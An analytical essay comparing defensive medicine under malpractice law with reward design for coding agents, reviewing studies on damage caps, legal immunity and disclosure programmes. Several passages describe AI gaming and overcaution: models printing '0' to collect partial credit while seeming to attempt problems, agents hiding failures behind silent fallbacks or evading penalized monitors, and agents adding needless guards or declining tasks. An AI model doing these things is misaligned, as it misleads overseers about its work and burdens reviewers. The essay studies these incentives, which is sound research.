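The same limit can also be reasonable for one task and far too tight for another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied one limit to six simulated robot tasks, and every training method earned almost no reward on two of them. In *HASARD* (2025), a set of tasks in which agents navigate by sight, tighter limits led to lower rewards. A coding agent with a fixed limit on failed commands could have similar trouble on tasks that need much trial and error.

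### Rewards for declining in coding

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains coding agents with several different penalties for a wrong patch and a neutral score for declining. At least one recent coding reward gives declining the lowest score. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an agent scores −0.5 for submitting no edit to a project and −0.25 for submitting one too malformed to apply. This scoring discourages giving up on real bugs, but it could also teach an agent to change something when it should ask a question or leave the code alone.

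*Turbo Harness* (2026) trains a model to modify the program that runs another agent, and lets it reply that no change is needed. The penalty for that reply is 0.05 points on five sets of tasks and zero on the two coding sets. The tasks differ in too many other ways for this to test the effect of the penalty.

*Agnostics* (2025) comes closest, because the researchers changed the score for one kind of failure. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming-contest problems in Lua, and gave 0.2 points to a program that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. A program that passed every test still earned 1. These models solved fewer problems than one trained without the partial credit. Some of their programs ignored the problem and printed "0", which amounts to declining the task while appearing to attempt it.

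A real attempt can also receive the 0.2 if it runs and gives a wrong answer, so printing "0" has a higher expected reward only when an attempt is more than four times as likely to crash as to pass. That can easily happen on hard problems early in training. The result is also relevant to the reward schemes that score a wrong output above a crash, because it shows that at least one model has learned to collect the safe partial credit instead of trying to solve the problem.

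## Does the threat of lawsuits make doctors order unneeded care?

American states have changed how easily patients can sue doctors and for how much, which is a rough version of the missing penalty experiment.

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with a headache. The doctor is almost sure it is a migraine, but a few patients with the same symptoms have a bleed in the brain. If the doctor sends the patient home and misses a bleed, the family can sue. A CT scan that finds nothing reassures the patient, and an insurer pays most of the bill. The scan also exposes the patient to radiation, occupies a scanner and may show a harmless spot that leads to more tests, but few people sue over these harms.

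In a malpractice case, an American patient has to prove that the doctor had a duty to treat them, breached it by falling short of professional standards, and thereby caused an injury that the courts can compensate (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*). A missed bleed can meet all of these conditions, which makes it a visible failure for the doctor. But an unneeded scan seldom causes an injury that anyone can trace to it, so most of its cost is hidden.

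Defensive medicine means ordering or avoiding care mainly to reduce legal risk rather than to help the patient. The risk is real but only partly financial. In data from 2016 to 2022, 31% of American doctors had been sued at some point in their careers, but over 70% of the claims led to no payment, and most doctors carry insurance against damages. A lawsuit still brings stress, lost time and harm to the doctor's reputation. A law that only limits damages does little to prevent these harms unless it also makes patients less likely to sue.

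### Extra care and avoidance

Doctors can lower their legal risk by ordering extra care, such as another scan, or by turning away patients whose operations might go badly. Researchers call the first "assurance" and the second "avoidance".

If the threat of lawsuits recedes, doctors may order fewer needless scans, which lowers spending, but also take on more risky operations, which raises it. Total spending could rise or fall, so a study that measures only the total may find no change even though doctors are behaving differently. Ordering a needless scan resembles a coding agent adding needless guards, while avoiding a risky operation resembles the agent declining the task.

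The number of doctors in a state gives some evidence of avoidance. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, several studies found that states gained doctors after they capped damages for pain and suffering, although others found no change. One study found an increase in high-risk specialties but not in low-risk ones, as one would expect if fear of lawsuits had been keeping doctors away.

### What doctors report about themselves

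In surveys, defensive medicine looks almost universal. Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six high-risk specialties in 2003. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005) reports that nine out of ten practised defensive medicine, which included avoiding patients with complex problems. In a Massachusetts survey, emergency doctors estimated that 30% of the CT scans and 19% of the MRI scans they ordered were defensive.

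The Pennsylvania figure counts doctors who practised defensively "sometimes or often", so a doctor who orders one defensive scan a month can count the same as one who orders several a day. The survey also took place during a malpractice insurance crisis, when doctors were especially aware of the issue and many wanted the law changed.

Even a candid doctor may not know why they ordered a scan. A single scan can satisfy the doctor's wish to be thorough, reassure the patient, follow the hospital's usual practice and protect against a lawsuit. When asked about lawsuits, the doctor may attribute the whole decision to legal risk. Katz (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, adds that doctors overestimate their risk of being sued, and that their sense of the risk rarely matches how strict their state's law is.

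The survey answers are good evidence that doctors worry about lawsuits. To find out how much extra care doctors order because of that worry, researchers have to look at what they do when the legal risk changes.

### Heart patients after the reforms of the 1980s

The best-known study of this kind is Kessler and McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996). It used data on all elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Some states passed laws in this period that directly reduced doctors' liability, for example by capping damages. These laws reduced medical spending by 5 to 9 percent without substantially affecting deaths or complications.

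If spending falls and patients do no worse, the lost care was probably not helping them much. This measures overcaution almost directly and is much better evidence than asking doctors about their motives.

However, Medicare was changing how it paid hospitals at about the same time. *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017) describes a later check by the Congressional Budget Office. The office first found that damage caps cut Medicare's hospital spending by 5.2%. When it accounted for hospital prices before the new payment system began in 1984, the estimate fell to 1.6%, too small to distinguish from zero. The payment reform may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of the malpractice laws.

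### Patients who cannot sue

The US Military Health System offers a cleaner comparison because some of its patients have no right to sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied this system, which insures service members, their families and military retirees, in *Defensive Medicine*. Whether a patient can sue depends on who they are and where they are treated.

| Patient | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
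|---|---|---|
| Active-duty service member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber measured how service members' care differed between military and civilian hospitals. They then subtracted the same difference for family members and retirees, who can sue at either, because military hospitals may treat everyone less intensively. The remaining difference should be the effect of immunity from lawsuits. They also studied closures of military hospitals, which moved many service members to hospitals where they could sue.

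*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes data on nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Both methods showed that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care. Their diagnostic testing was 22% lower, so most of the defensive care was diagnostic. The researchers found no sign in deaths or readmissions that these patients did worse, but they did not consider this conclusive.

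The 22% is fairly close to what the Massachusetts doctors estimated for their own scans. This suggests that the survey estimates of how much care is due to the threat of lawsuits are less inflated for testing than for medicine as a whole.

The study may understate the effect, because doctors at a military hospital treat service members alongside families who can sue, and they probably carry some habits over from one group to the other. On the other hand, military doctors are more likely to be on a salary than other doctors, and service members are healthier than most patients, so the finding may not apply as well elsewhere. Frakes and Gruber call it "suggestive evidence", despite their large dataset.

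### Emergency departments under a weaker standard

If fear of lawsuits drove a fifth or more of emergency scans, a law that nearly abolished those lawsuits should have noticeably reduced scanning. Texas passed such a law in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina did in 2005. The laws changed what patients hurt in emergency care had to show, from ordinary negligence to gross negligence. Gross negligence usually means that the doctor knew serious injury was likely and went ahead with "conscious indifference".

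This was a stronger change than a cap on damages. Courts usually define malpractice as a departure from what other doctors do, so if every doctor in town scans every patient with a headache, a doctor who doesn't is taking a legal risk. A cap leaves that pressure in place, but a doctor who can give any reasonable explanation for a decision is very unlikely to have been grossly negligent.

In *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014) examined 3.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients to 1,166 hospitals between 1997 and 2011. They compared each of the three states that had reformed their malpractice laws with five nearby states that had not. If the share of visits with a scan rose by five percentage points in Texas after the reform and by seven in its neighbours, they would attribute a two-point reduction to the law. They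 also adjusted for patients' ages and diagnoses and for lasting differences between hospitals.

| Estimated effect of the law (95% confidence interval) | Visits with a CT or MRI scan, percentage points | Visits ending in a hospital admission, percentage points | Charges per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.2 (−1.2 to 1.6) | 0.0 (−0.9 to 0.9) | 1.2% (−1.4% to 3.8%) |
| Georgia | 0.6 (−3.3 to 4.5) | −0.2 (−1.2 to 0.9) | −3.6% (−6.2% to −0.9%) |
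| South Carolina | 0.0 (−0.9 to 1.0) | −0.2 (−4.0 to 1.4) | 1.2% (−2.2% to 4.6%) |

Neither scans nor admissions, the two precautions that emergency doctors most often call defensive, fell detectably in any of the three states. The only clear change was the fall in charges in Georgia. If the nine comparisons are independent, there is about a 9% chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck. Waxman and colleagues also point out that billing practices may have changed differently from state to state.

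This null result is informative because it rules out large effects. Between 21% and 23% of visits in the three states involved a scan. If 30% of those scans had been defensive and the law had ended them, the rate would have fallen by more than six percentage points. A 22% cut, as in the military study, would have lowered it by almost five points. The confidence intervals exclude falls that large in all three states, but a fall of one point in Texas, or three in Georgia, would fit the data.

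The doctors may not have believed that the law protected them. Waxman and colleagues accept that this is partly true, but say the same objection applies to any legal reform. The threat of lawsuits did shrink in Texas, where a wider package of reforms in 2003 was associated with 60% fewer malpractice claims across all specialties and 70% less money paid out.

Their interpretation is that doctors are "less motivated by legal risk than they believe themselves to be". Besides fearing lawsuits, doctors dislike risk more generally, and ordering the scan may still be the easiest thing to do after the legal reason is gone.

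### More tests after damage caps

Moghtaderi and colleagues studied a more common reform, the cap on damages for pain and suffering. They compared the nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005 with 20 that had no cap, following a random sample of about two million Medicare patients a year from 1999 to 2011.

Allowing for a gradual response, cardiac stress tests rose by about 5 a year per 1,000 patients after the caps, from a starting rate of 96. CT scans rose by 6 per 1,000, from 190. Both increases were statistically significant, while the rise in MRI scans was smaller and less certain. Invasive heart procedures became less common. Catheterization, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages, fell by around 4%, and so did operations to reopen or bypass the arteries.

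Paik, Black and Hyman (2017), in *Damage caps and defensive medicine, revisited*, looked at total Medicare spending in the same nine states. Caps had no significant effect on hospital spending but predicted about 4% higher spending on Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' services.

The caps may not have caused all of the rise in testing. Stress tests were already increasing faster in the nine states before the caps, and the rise in CT scans disappeared when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend. In a separate analysis that built a tailored comparison group for each state, stress testing rose in six states and fell in three. The increase in spending on scans was more robust. The data contain no sign of the overall fall that the usual account of defensive medicine predicts, and the published version of the paper reports the same pattern.

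These results also overlap with the emergency department study. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina are among the nine states, and both teams used a 5% sample of Medicare patients from roughly the same years. The two studies are therefore better treated as analyses of the same episode than as independent confirmations.

Other studies of caps and testing have conflicting results. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite one in which doctors ordered fewer X-rays and similar scans at office visits after damage caps. *Evaluating the impact of 2011 tort reform limiting noneconomic damages* (Brotman, Ellenbogen and colleagues, 2025) examines tests, scans and procedures after North Carolina and Tennessee capped damages, and the review lists its result as no effect.

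### When one test leads to another

Moghtaderi and colleagues offer an explanation that makes the rise in stress tests less puzzling. A doctor who suspects heart disease can start with a stress test, which is safe but often ambiguous, or go straight to catheterization, which is more accurate but invasive. In a companion study, they found that doctors checked about the same share of patients for heart disease after the caps as before. But doctors started with a stress test more often, and sent far fewer patients for catheterization or surgery after one. Doctors apparently became more willing to accept an uncertain answer.

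If so, counting tests is a poor way to measure defensive medicine here, because a doctor under less legal pressure ordered more of the mild test and fewer of the invasive ones.

Much of the harm from overtesting also comes from the follow-up. Suppose 1,000 low-risk patients, 10 of whom have a disease, take a test that finds 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. It will flag about 50 healthy people as well as the 9 sick ones, so most of the follow-up tests will be on people who never needed the first one. A stress test does little harm in itself, but it can lead to catheterization and then to bypass surgery, which some patients don't survive and others take a long time to recover from.

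Moghtaderi and colleagues found no evidence that caps affected death rates, which suggests that the procedures doctors stopped doing had little value. But death rates don't capture every harm, and a few studies in Courtemanche and Garuccio's review suggest that caps made care less safe. One found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps, and another found more non-fatal safety incidents. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore prevent some carelessness as well as cause some unneeded care.

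### Births

Births are a useful test because the main precaution, a caesarean section, is an operation that can itself lead to a lawsuit. A doctor who fears being sued over a difficult delivery can perform one, but if it injures the mother, that doctor is an obvious person to sue.

Currie and MacLeod (2008) found that different legal reforms had opposite effects on the use of childbirth procedures. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio's summary, caesareans and complications increased after states capped damages for pain and suffering. Caesareans, induced labours and complications all fell after states limited joint and several liability.

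Under joint and several liability, a patient who wins a case against several defendants can collect the full award from any one of them, so a careless doctor may escape much of the bill if the hospital has more money. Limiting this rule ties what each defendant pays more closely to that defendant's share of the fault. Doctors performed fewer caesareans after this reform, and more after the one that reduced the penalty for doing harm. This fits the idea that the threat of a lawsuit had been restraining unneeded caesareans rather than encouraging them.

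In a later paper, Frakes and Gruber applied their military comparison to births and got a similar result. Immunity from lawsuits increased caesareans, even though it had reduced diagnostic tests in the same health system. The immunity had no detectable effect on how mothers and babies fared.

The wider evidence on births is inconsistent, though the explanation is attractive. At least five studies found no effect of caps on caesareans, either overall or in an important group of patients. Two found that caps reduced caesareans in lower-risk pregnancies, where an operation is more likely to be defensive. Across all reforms and procedures, Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings of a decrease, ten of an increase and 30 of no detectable change, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one finding.

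### Do doctors who do more get sued less?

All this assumes that extra care protects the doctor. *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* (2015) found that doctors who spent more on their patients faced fewer malpractice claims afterwards.

That is what the theory needs, since the precaution seems to work, at least for the doctor.

But no one assigned the doctors in the study to spend more or less. High spenders may be more careful in other ways, talk longer with patients, or work at hospitals where fewer things go wrong. A doctor who simply ordered more scans might gain none of this protection. The study also doesn't show whether the extra spending was wasteful. If the scans caught diseases in time, patients had less reason to sue because their care was better. And the study doesn't show why the doctors spent more. They could have been cautious, well paid for it, or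 treating patients who wanted everything done.

### Payment and other reasons to do more

Under fee-for-service payment, doctors and hospitals earn a fee for each service they provide, so a doctor who orders a scan to guard against a lawsuit often makes money from it too. This financial motive would remain even without the threat of lawsuits.

This could help explain why the two strongest studies disagree. Waxman and colleagues studied patients in the fee-for-service part of Medicare and found no effect. Frakes and Gruber studied a system with many salaried doctors and found a fifth less testing. Perhaps fear of lawsuits makes a visible difference mainly where payment doesn't already encourage extra care. Frakes (2015) presents evidence that the amount of defensive medicine depends on how strongly doctors' financial incentives encourage excess care. But the two studies can't settle the question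 because they differ in too many other ways, including the patients' ages, the type of hospital care, and the size of the legal change, since total immunity is a bigger change than a weaker standard.

Doctors may also respond to the legal risk they perceive rather than the risk the law creates. One study in Courtemanche and Garuccio's review found that reforms reduced doctors' sense of legal pressure, while another found little or no relationship between reforms and that sense of pressure. A reform that doesn't reduce doctors' fear of lawsuits can fail to change their behaviour, even when that fear drives it.

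A Belgian experiment tested perceived risk more directly. *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?* (2023) showed doctors videos of patients who had the same symptoms, concerns and preferences but either spoke critically or did not. When the patient spoke critically, doctors chose treatment more intensive than expert panels considered acceptable about 11 percentage points more often, even though the law was the same in both cases. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how likely the doctors thought a lawsuit was. However, the doctors only said what they would do, and the researchers varied the patient's manner rather than the fear of a lawsuit, so something else about a hostile patient could explain the result.

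### How much of it is there?

In the broadest recent assessment, Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed over 100 findings and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce doctors' legal risk, overall spending, and the number of services other than tests and obstetric care, without making patients worse off. They found no clear effect on diagnostic tests or obstetric care.

Doctors admit to ordering extra tests more often than any other unneeded care, so it is odd that tests are the exception. The pattern makes more sense if doctors order tests for many reasons and if doctors under less pressure replace invasive procedures with milder ones, as the heart studies suggest.

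The conclusion about overall spending seems slightly overstated. In the more rigorous studies, the reforms mostly either reduced spending or made no detectable difference, and two studies found that caps raised spending on doctors' services. Counting significant results also gives a small, noisy study the same weight as a large one, and many of the studies examine the same few waves of reform. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the review, and hospitals have an interest in lower liability, though the review does include findings that weaken the case for reform.

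The evidence suggests that the threat of lawsuits has a modest effect. The military study is the best evidence that legal risk causes some unneeded testing, but the emergency department study is the main reason to doubt that it causes most of it.

Estimates of the national cost vary accordingly. Waxman and colleagues mention a widely cited figure of $210 billion a year, which they think may be too high. *National Costs of the Medical Liability System* (Mello, Chandra and colleagues, 2010) estimates that the whole liability system costs $55.6 billion a year, including about $46 billion for defensive medicine. The $55.6 billion total is sometimes cited as the cost of defensive medicine alone, as it seems to be in *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* (2020), which also quotes an earlier estimate of 3% to 4% of health care costs. Katz puts the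 share at 2.8%.

Each of these figures is an estimate for all patients extrapolated from an effect found in some, so it depends heavily on whether those patients are soldiers who cannot sue or pensioners in a Texas emergency department. It also depends on what counts as defensive care. A scan with a one in 5,000 chance of finding something serious has some benefit for the patient, and whether it is defensive depends on how much that chance is worth and which of the doctor's several motives was decisive.

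## What does the medical evidence suggest for reward design?

A doctor who orders a needless scan and a coding agent that adds a needless guard have similar incentives. Both reduce the chance of a failure that would count against them, while someone else bears most of the burden. Governments and hospitals have tried several ways to change doctors' incentives, and some have rough equivalents in reward design, though the analogy is imperfect.

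| Medicine | Coding agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over a missed diagnosis | A failed test | Lawsuits are rare, but every training attempt gets a score |
| An unneeded scan | An unneeded guard or rerun | The doctor may earn a fee for the scan, but a pass/fail reward pays nothing for the guard |
| The insurer who pays for the scan | The reviewer who reads the guard | The insurer gets a bill for each scan, but the reviewer's time usually goes unrecorded |
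| A risky patient turned away | A task declined | Turning the patient away avoids the lawsuit, but under a pass/fail reward declining scores the same as failing |
| An error the patient never hears about | A silent fallback | The doctor often knows about the error, but possibly nobody knows about the fallback |

### Fear, fees and scores

Few doctors face malpractice claims often enough to learn from them. In a study that Katz cites, providers who spent about $20,000 per hospital stay had a 1.5% chance of a claim each year, and those who spent about $39,000 had a 0.3% chance. Even at the higher rate, a provider would face one claim every 67 years on average. Doctors therefore can't tell from experience whether ordering one more scan a week helps prevent claims, and have to rely on what colleagues say and their own level of worry.

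A model in training can fail thousands of times, and each score depends on what it did. Its caution is therefore likely to match the penalties in its tests more closely than a doctor's caution matches the actual legal risk. Doctors tend to overestimate that risk, so this difference makes overcaution less likely in agents. But training can also reinforce a precaution whose benefit is too small for any doctor to notice.

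Courts also make many mistakes. *Evaluation of Options for Medical Malpractice System Reform* (Mello and Kachalia, 2010) cites a study in which about a quarter of claims involving a medical error ended without payment, and about a quarter of claims without an error ended with payment. A doctor who did nothing wrong can still lose, so it may be worth having a clear scan to show the court. Tests also sometimes fail correct patches, but a designer who notices can fix the test and rescore the patch.

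Doctors have some reasons for restraint that agents trained on a pass/fail reward don't. A scan can take up a doctor's time, and it exposes a patient the doctor may care about to radiation. In the earlier formula, $w$ is the share of a precaution's burden that counts against whoever takes it. A pass/fail reward sets $w$ to zero. For a salaried doctor, $w$ is probably small but positive, and for a doctor paid by the scan it may be negative, because even a useless scan earns a fee. Based on $w$ alone, we would expect agents to be more cautious than salaried doctors and less cautious than doctors paid by the scan.

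Habits can also outlast their causes. *Defensive Medicine in an Emergency Department* suggests that doctors may keep ordering a test out of routine after forgetting that they first ordered it out of fear. A model can likewise keep writing useless guards after the penalty that led to them is removed. However, a designer can return to an earlier version of the model and train it again with a different reward, or train two copies side by side, which is impossible with a state's doctors.

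### Clear standards and safe harbours

Frakes and Jena think liability reforms may have had limited effects because courts still judge doctors by what other doctors do. They find signs that doctors respond more to changes in that standard.

One such change was a switch from local to national standards. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) estimates that when a state made this switch, its use of various treatments and tests moved 30–50% closer to the national rate. For example, a state that had used a procedure 20% more than the national rate would end up 10–14% above it.

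This is good evidence that doctors respond to what the law requires of them. The legal standard is less clearly a remedy for excess, because a state below the national rate would move up towards it. Similarly, a grader that compared an agent's patches with those of other agents would discourage unusually bloated patches but accept whatever amount of bloat was normal.

A safe harbour sets the standard in advance, so a doctor can defend against a malpractice claim by showing that they followed an approved guideline. Maine tried this in the 1990s. Emergency doctors there tended to X-ray the neck of anyone who arrived strapped to a board after a car crash, although a fracture is extremely unlikely in a conscious patient with no neck pain or neurological signs. One of the guidelines set out when the X-ray was needed, and a doctor who followed it could cite it in court.

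The results were disappointing. According to Mello and Kachalia, Maine's 22 guidelines covered an estimated 3–4% of medical practice in the state, and after five years insurers knew of only one claim in which a doctor had used one as a defence. Caesarean rates fell among participating doctors, but they fell as much or more in the comparison groups. Only 38% of doctors thought the project had reduced their legal risk, and one in five said it had changed how they practised. Many said they had already been following the guidelines. The one clear improvement was that participating doctors got better than others at following the guidelines on fetal distress.

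*Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, couldn't determine whether defensive medicine had changed, partly because the state's main insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems. A similar project in Florida, which covered caesareans, attracted only 20% of obstetricians. Oregon never had a safe harbour, but *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014) estimates that one would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in 1% of 266 past claims.

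These projects protected doctors in so few situations that they are weak evidence of what full protection would do. Another limitation is that Maine's guidelines gave a legal defence to doctors who followed them but didn't penalise those who X-rayed every neck anyway.

For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent of a clinical guideline is a stated limit on checking, such as an instruction to run one named test file. Luo and colleagues found that agents mostly kept to such limits, so this remedy has worked much better for agents than for doctors. This is probably because a limit written for one task fits that task exactly, whereas a doctor has to decide whether a guideline fits the patient, and a court may disagree.

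But those limits were in the agents' instructions. Putting a safe harbour into the reward is a different and more speculative idea. Suppose a user tells an agent to run only the login tests, and the agent obeys, but its patch breaks the billing page. An ordinary outcome reward gives the attempt zero, which discourages obeying the limit as well as writing the bug. The designer could leave the billing tests out of the score whenever the user has ruled out running them, but the agent would have no incentive to protect the billing page by other means, such as reading the code more carefully.

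### Credit for admitting a failure

Since 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals have investigated possible medical errors, told patients what they found and offered compensation when the hospital was at fault. When they find no error, they explain why and fight the claim if necessary.

Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays, although many doctors had feared that disclosure would invite more. Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospitals' revenue. The study had no control group, and claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so the programme may explain only part of the decline.

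Staff also reported more incidents, from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. The programme may have contributed by making it safer to report errors, but something else was also encouraging reports. They had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000, before the programme began.

Other hospitals have had more trouble. The federal health research agency AHRQ describes a trial at five New York hospitals, where staff documented telling the patient or family about the problem in 79% of the first 125 cases but apologised and accepted responsibility in only 13%. Programme staff judged that 30 of the cases had every element of negligence, yet thought compensation appropriate in only nine of them. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) found that some Massachusetts hospitals had fewer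 new claims and lower legal costs than earlier trends implied, and that none did worse. *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* (LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz, 2023) argues that this analysis has three serious statistical flaws.

Only one of the studies here concerns needless care. In *Changes in Physician Practice Patterns after Implementation of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*, Helmchen, McDonald and Lambert (2016) compared patients admitted with chest pain at a Chicago hospital that adopted such a programme with those at other hospitals in the county. After the programme began, quarterly growth in radiology charges fell by 6.5 percentage points relative to the other hospitals, and growth in laboratory charges fell by 3.7 points.

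That effect is encouraging but almost implausibly large. If a gap of 6.5 points a quarter lasted three years, radiology charges would be about half of what the earlier trend implied. Less fear of lawsuits seems unlikely to do that alone. Helmchen and colleagues found no evidence that changes in staff, patients or billing explained the result, but a single hospital can change in many ways at once.

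The matching hypothesis for agents is that they should get credit for reporting a failure openly, but this credit can also reward them for not trying. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and an agent that can't fix a bug could write a silent fallback with a 30% chance of passing the tests. An open report must earn more than 0.3 for the agent to prefer it. But the agent then also gains by reporting failure, without trying, on any task it has less than a 30% chance of solving. Models trained with partial credit for harmless wrong answers have learned to print "0" instead of attempting the problem.

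Michigan limits this kind of abuse by investigating before it pays. A trainer could similarly give credit only when the agent has made a real attempt and an independent check confirms the fault it reports. Another option is to score the report separately, so that it never replaces the patch. The closest support for separate scoring comes from experiments in which models answered every trivia question and stated their confidence, although a probability is easier to score than an explanation of what went wrong.

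Shame is one reason doctors conceal errors. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that human nature "strongly resists sharing information when something goes wrong", even after 25 years of efforts to make disclosure routine. An agent can learn to hide its failures without feeling anything like shame, because training will make open failures rarer if they score lower than hidden ones.

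### Keeping a record without a penalty

Sweden, Denmark and New Zealand go further than Michigan by separating compensation from blame. An injured patient applies to an administrative body and doesn't have to prove negligence. Mello and Kachalia estimate that Sweden and Denmark receive about 1,000 claims a year per million people and New Zealand 750, compared with 200 in the United States. Overheads are 10–20%, compared with 40% in the American system. The administrators collect the claims in databases and look for safety problems, and the higher claim rate gives them far more injuries to learn from.

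Mello and Kachalia predict that doctors in these countries could order either more or fewer needless tests, but they don't measure which happens. Doctors could become more defensive because more claims succeed when patients don't have to prove negligence, or less defensive because a successful claim carries less stigma.

Training can't be no-fault in the same sense, because a model needs failing scores to learn to write working code, whereas a doctor has already learned medicine by the time the compensation system matters. But a trainer can keep some measurements out of the reward. For example, a monitor could count silent fallbacks in every training attempt without reducing the reward for them.

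Deducting points for what the monitor flags changes what its count means. If the monitor looks for `try` blocks that return a default, and the model loses points for each one, the count may fall because the model has stopped hiding errors or because it hides them in ways the monitor misses. An unscored count avoids that problem, but it doesn't reduce silent fallbacks by itself. Engineers would have to use it to find weak tests and replace them, and the new tests would then affect the score. Monitoring can therefore be only partly separate from scoring, and whether this would work better than a direct deduction is an open question.

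### When only the penalty falls

American damage caps are the closest legal equivalent to lowering the penalty for failure, and their effects on needless care were mixed. The cost model partly predicts this. Suppose a scan lowers the chance of a lawsuit by one in 10,000, and a lawsuit would be as bad for the doctor as losing $100,000. The scan is then worth $10 to the doctor, and a reform that halves the harm from a lawsuit cuts this to $5.

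If ordering the scan takes $6 worth of the doctor's time, the doctor orders it before the reform and stops afterwards. If it takes no time, the doctor orders it in both cases. If the doctor earns a $30 fee for the scan, the doctor would order it even if lawsuits were abolished. Lowering the penalty therefore reduces needless care only when the cost to the doctor falls between the old benefit of ordering it and the new one.

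This fits the lower testing in the military system, where many doctors are on salary, and the lack of a detectable fall in fee-for-service emergency departments. But the confirmation is weak because neither study measured what a scan cost the doctors. With $w$ unknown, the model could have fit the opposite result almost as easily.

The simple model also can't explain why some precautions became more common after the penalty fell. Lowering $R$ in the condition $d \cdot R > w \cdot c$ can make a worthwhile precaution no longer worthwhile, but it can't do the reverse. The rise in cardiac stress tests makes sense only if doctors were choosing between two precautions and switched to the milder one. An agent might likewise replace one run of the whole test suite with several runs of a single file, which would increase the number of checks but reduce the time they take.

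For a coding agent with a pass/fail reward, lowering the penalty for failure should achieve even less than it did for doctors, because the size of the penalty doesn't affect which behaviour scores best. If the agent can decline a task, a lower penalty can matter because it makes declining less attractive, much as caps on malpractice damages may have drawn doctors to some states.

The evidence on caesareans suggests a different approach. In some studies, caesareans became more common after the legal threat weakened, apparently because doctors had been wary of being sued over the operation itself. A test that requires the price function to raise an error similarly discourages a silent fallback, because adding the fallback can make the code fail. Such a test can't discourage a duplicate date check or a needless rerun, which do no damage that a test could detect, so the reward would have to penalize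 them directly.

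## Can a reward put a price on needless code?

A reward can penalize needless code in small bug fixes. A trainer who knows the smallest change that repairs a program can deduct points for anything beyond it, and several experiments have cut needless edits this way with little loss of accuracy. Most programming work has no known smallest change, and the evidence for substitute measures is much weaker.

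### Distance from the smallest fix

*When Models Edit Too Much* takes 400 short, working Python functions and breaks each with one or two small changes, such as turning `<` into `<=`, so that the tests fail. The smallest repair is known in advance because it undoes those changes. In half the tasks, this means changing a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark).

They then measured how much further a model's repair went:

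$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C).$$

$C$ is the broken program, $G$ the smallest repair and $M$ the model's repair. The distance $d$ between two programs is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. If a function has 100 tokens and one is wrong, the smallest repair has a distance of 0.01 from $C$. A model that fixes the token and adds 60 tokens of input checks, or about six lines, produces a repair with a distance of 61/160, or 0.38. Its excess over the smallest repair is 0.37.

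Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with the smaller excess 95% of the time. But nobody asked them which repair they would rather run, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra checks were worth having.

The simplest remedy was a prompt asking models to fix the function "but keep as much of the original code as possible." Across 50 combinations of model and setting, this cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate from 81.5% to 83.7%. Excess fell from 0.30 to 0.16 for GPT-5.5 at high effort but hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.7, which edited little to begin with. A stricter instruction can reduce excess further. Telling Qwen3-14B to change at most three lines cut its excess from 0.123 to 0.024 and left its pass rate about the same.

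### Copying minimal fixes or scoring the model's own

The researchers also used four methods to train Qwen3-4B to make small repairs. They tested each version on the kinds of bug it had trained on and on 20 new kinds. They checked general coding ability with LiveCodeBench, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
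|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the smallest fix | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitate its own smallest working fixes | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer its smallest working fix to its largest (DPO) | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model that imitated the smallest fixes mostly learned to reverse the kinds of damage it had seen. Its tiny average excess on new bugs is not an achievement, because the average includes only working repairs and more than half of its repairs failed.

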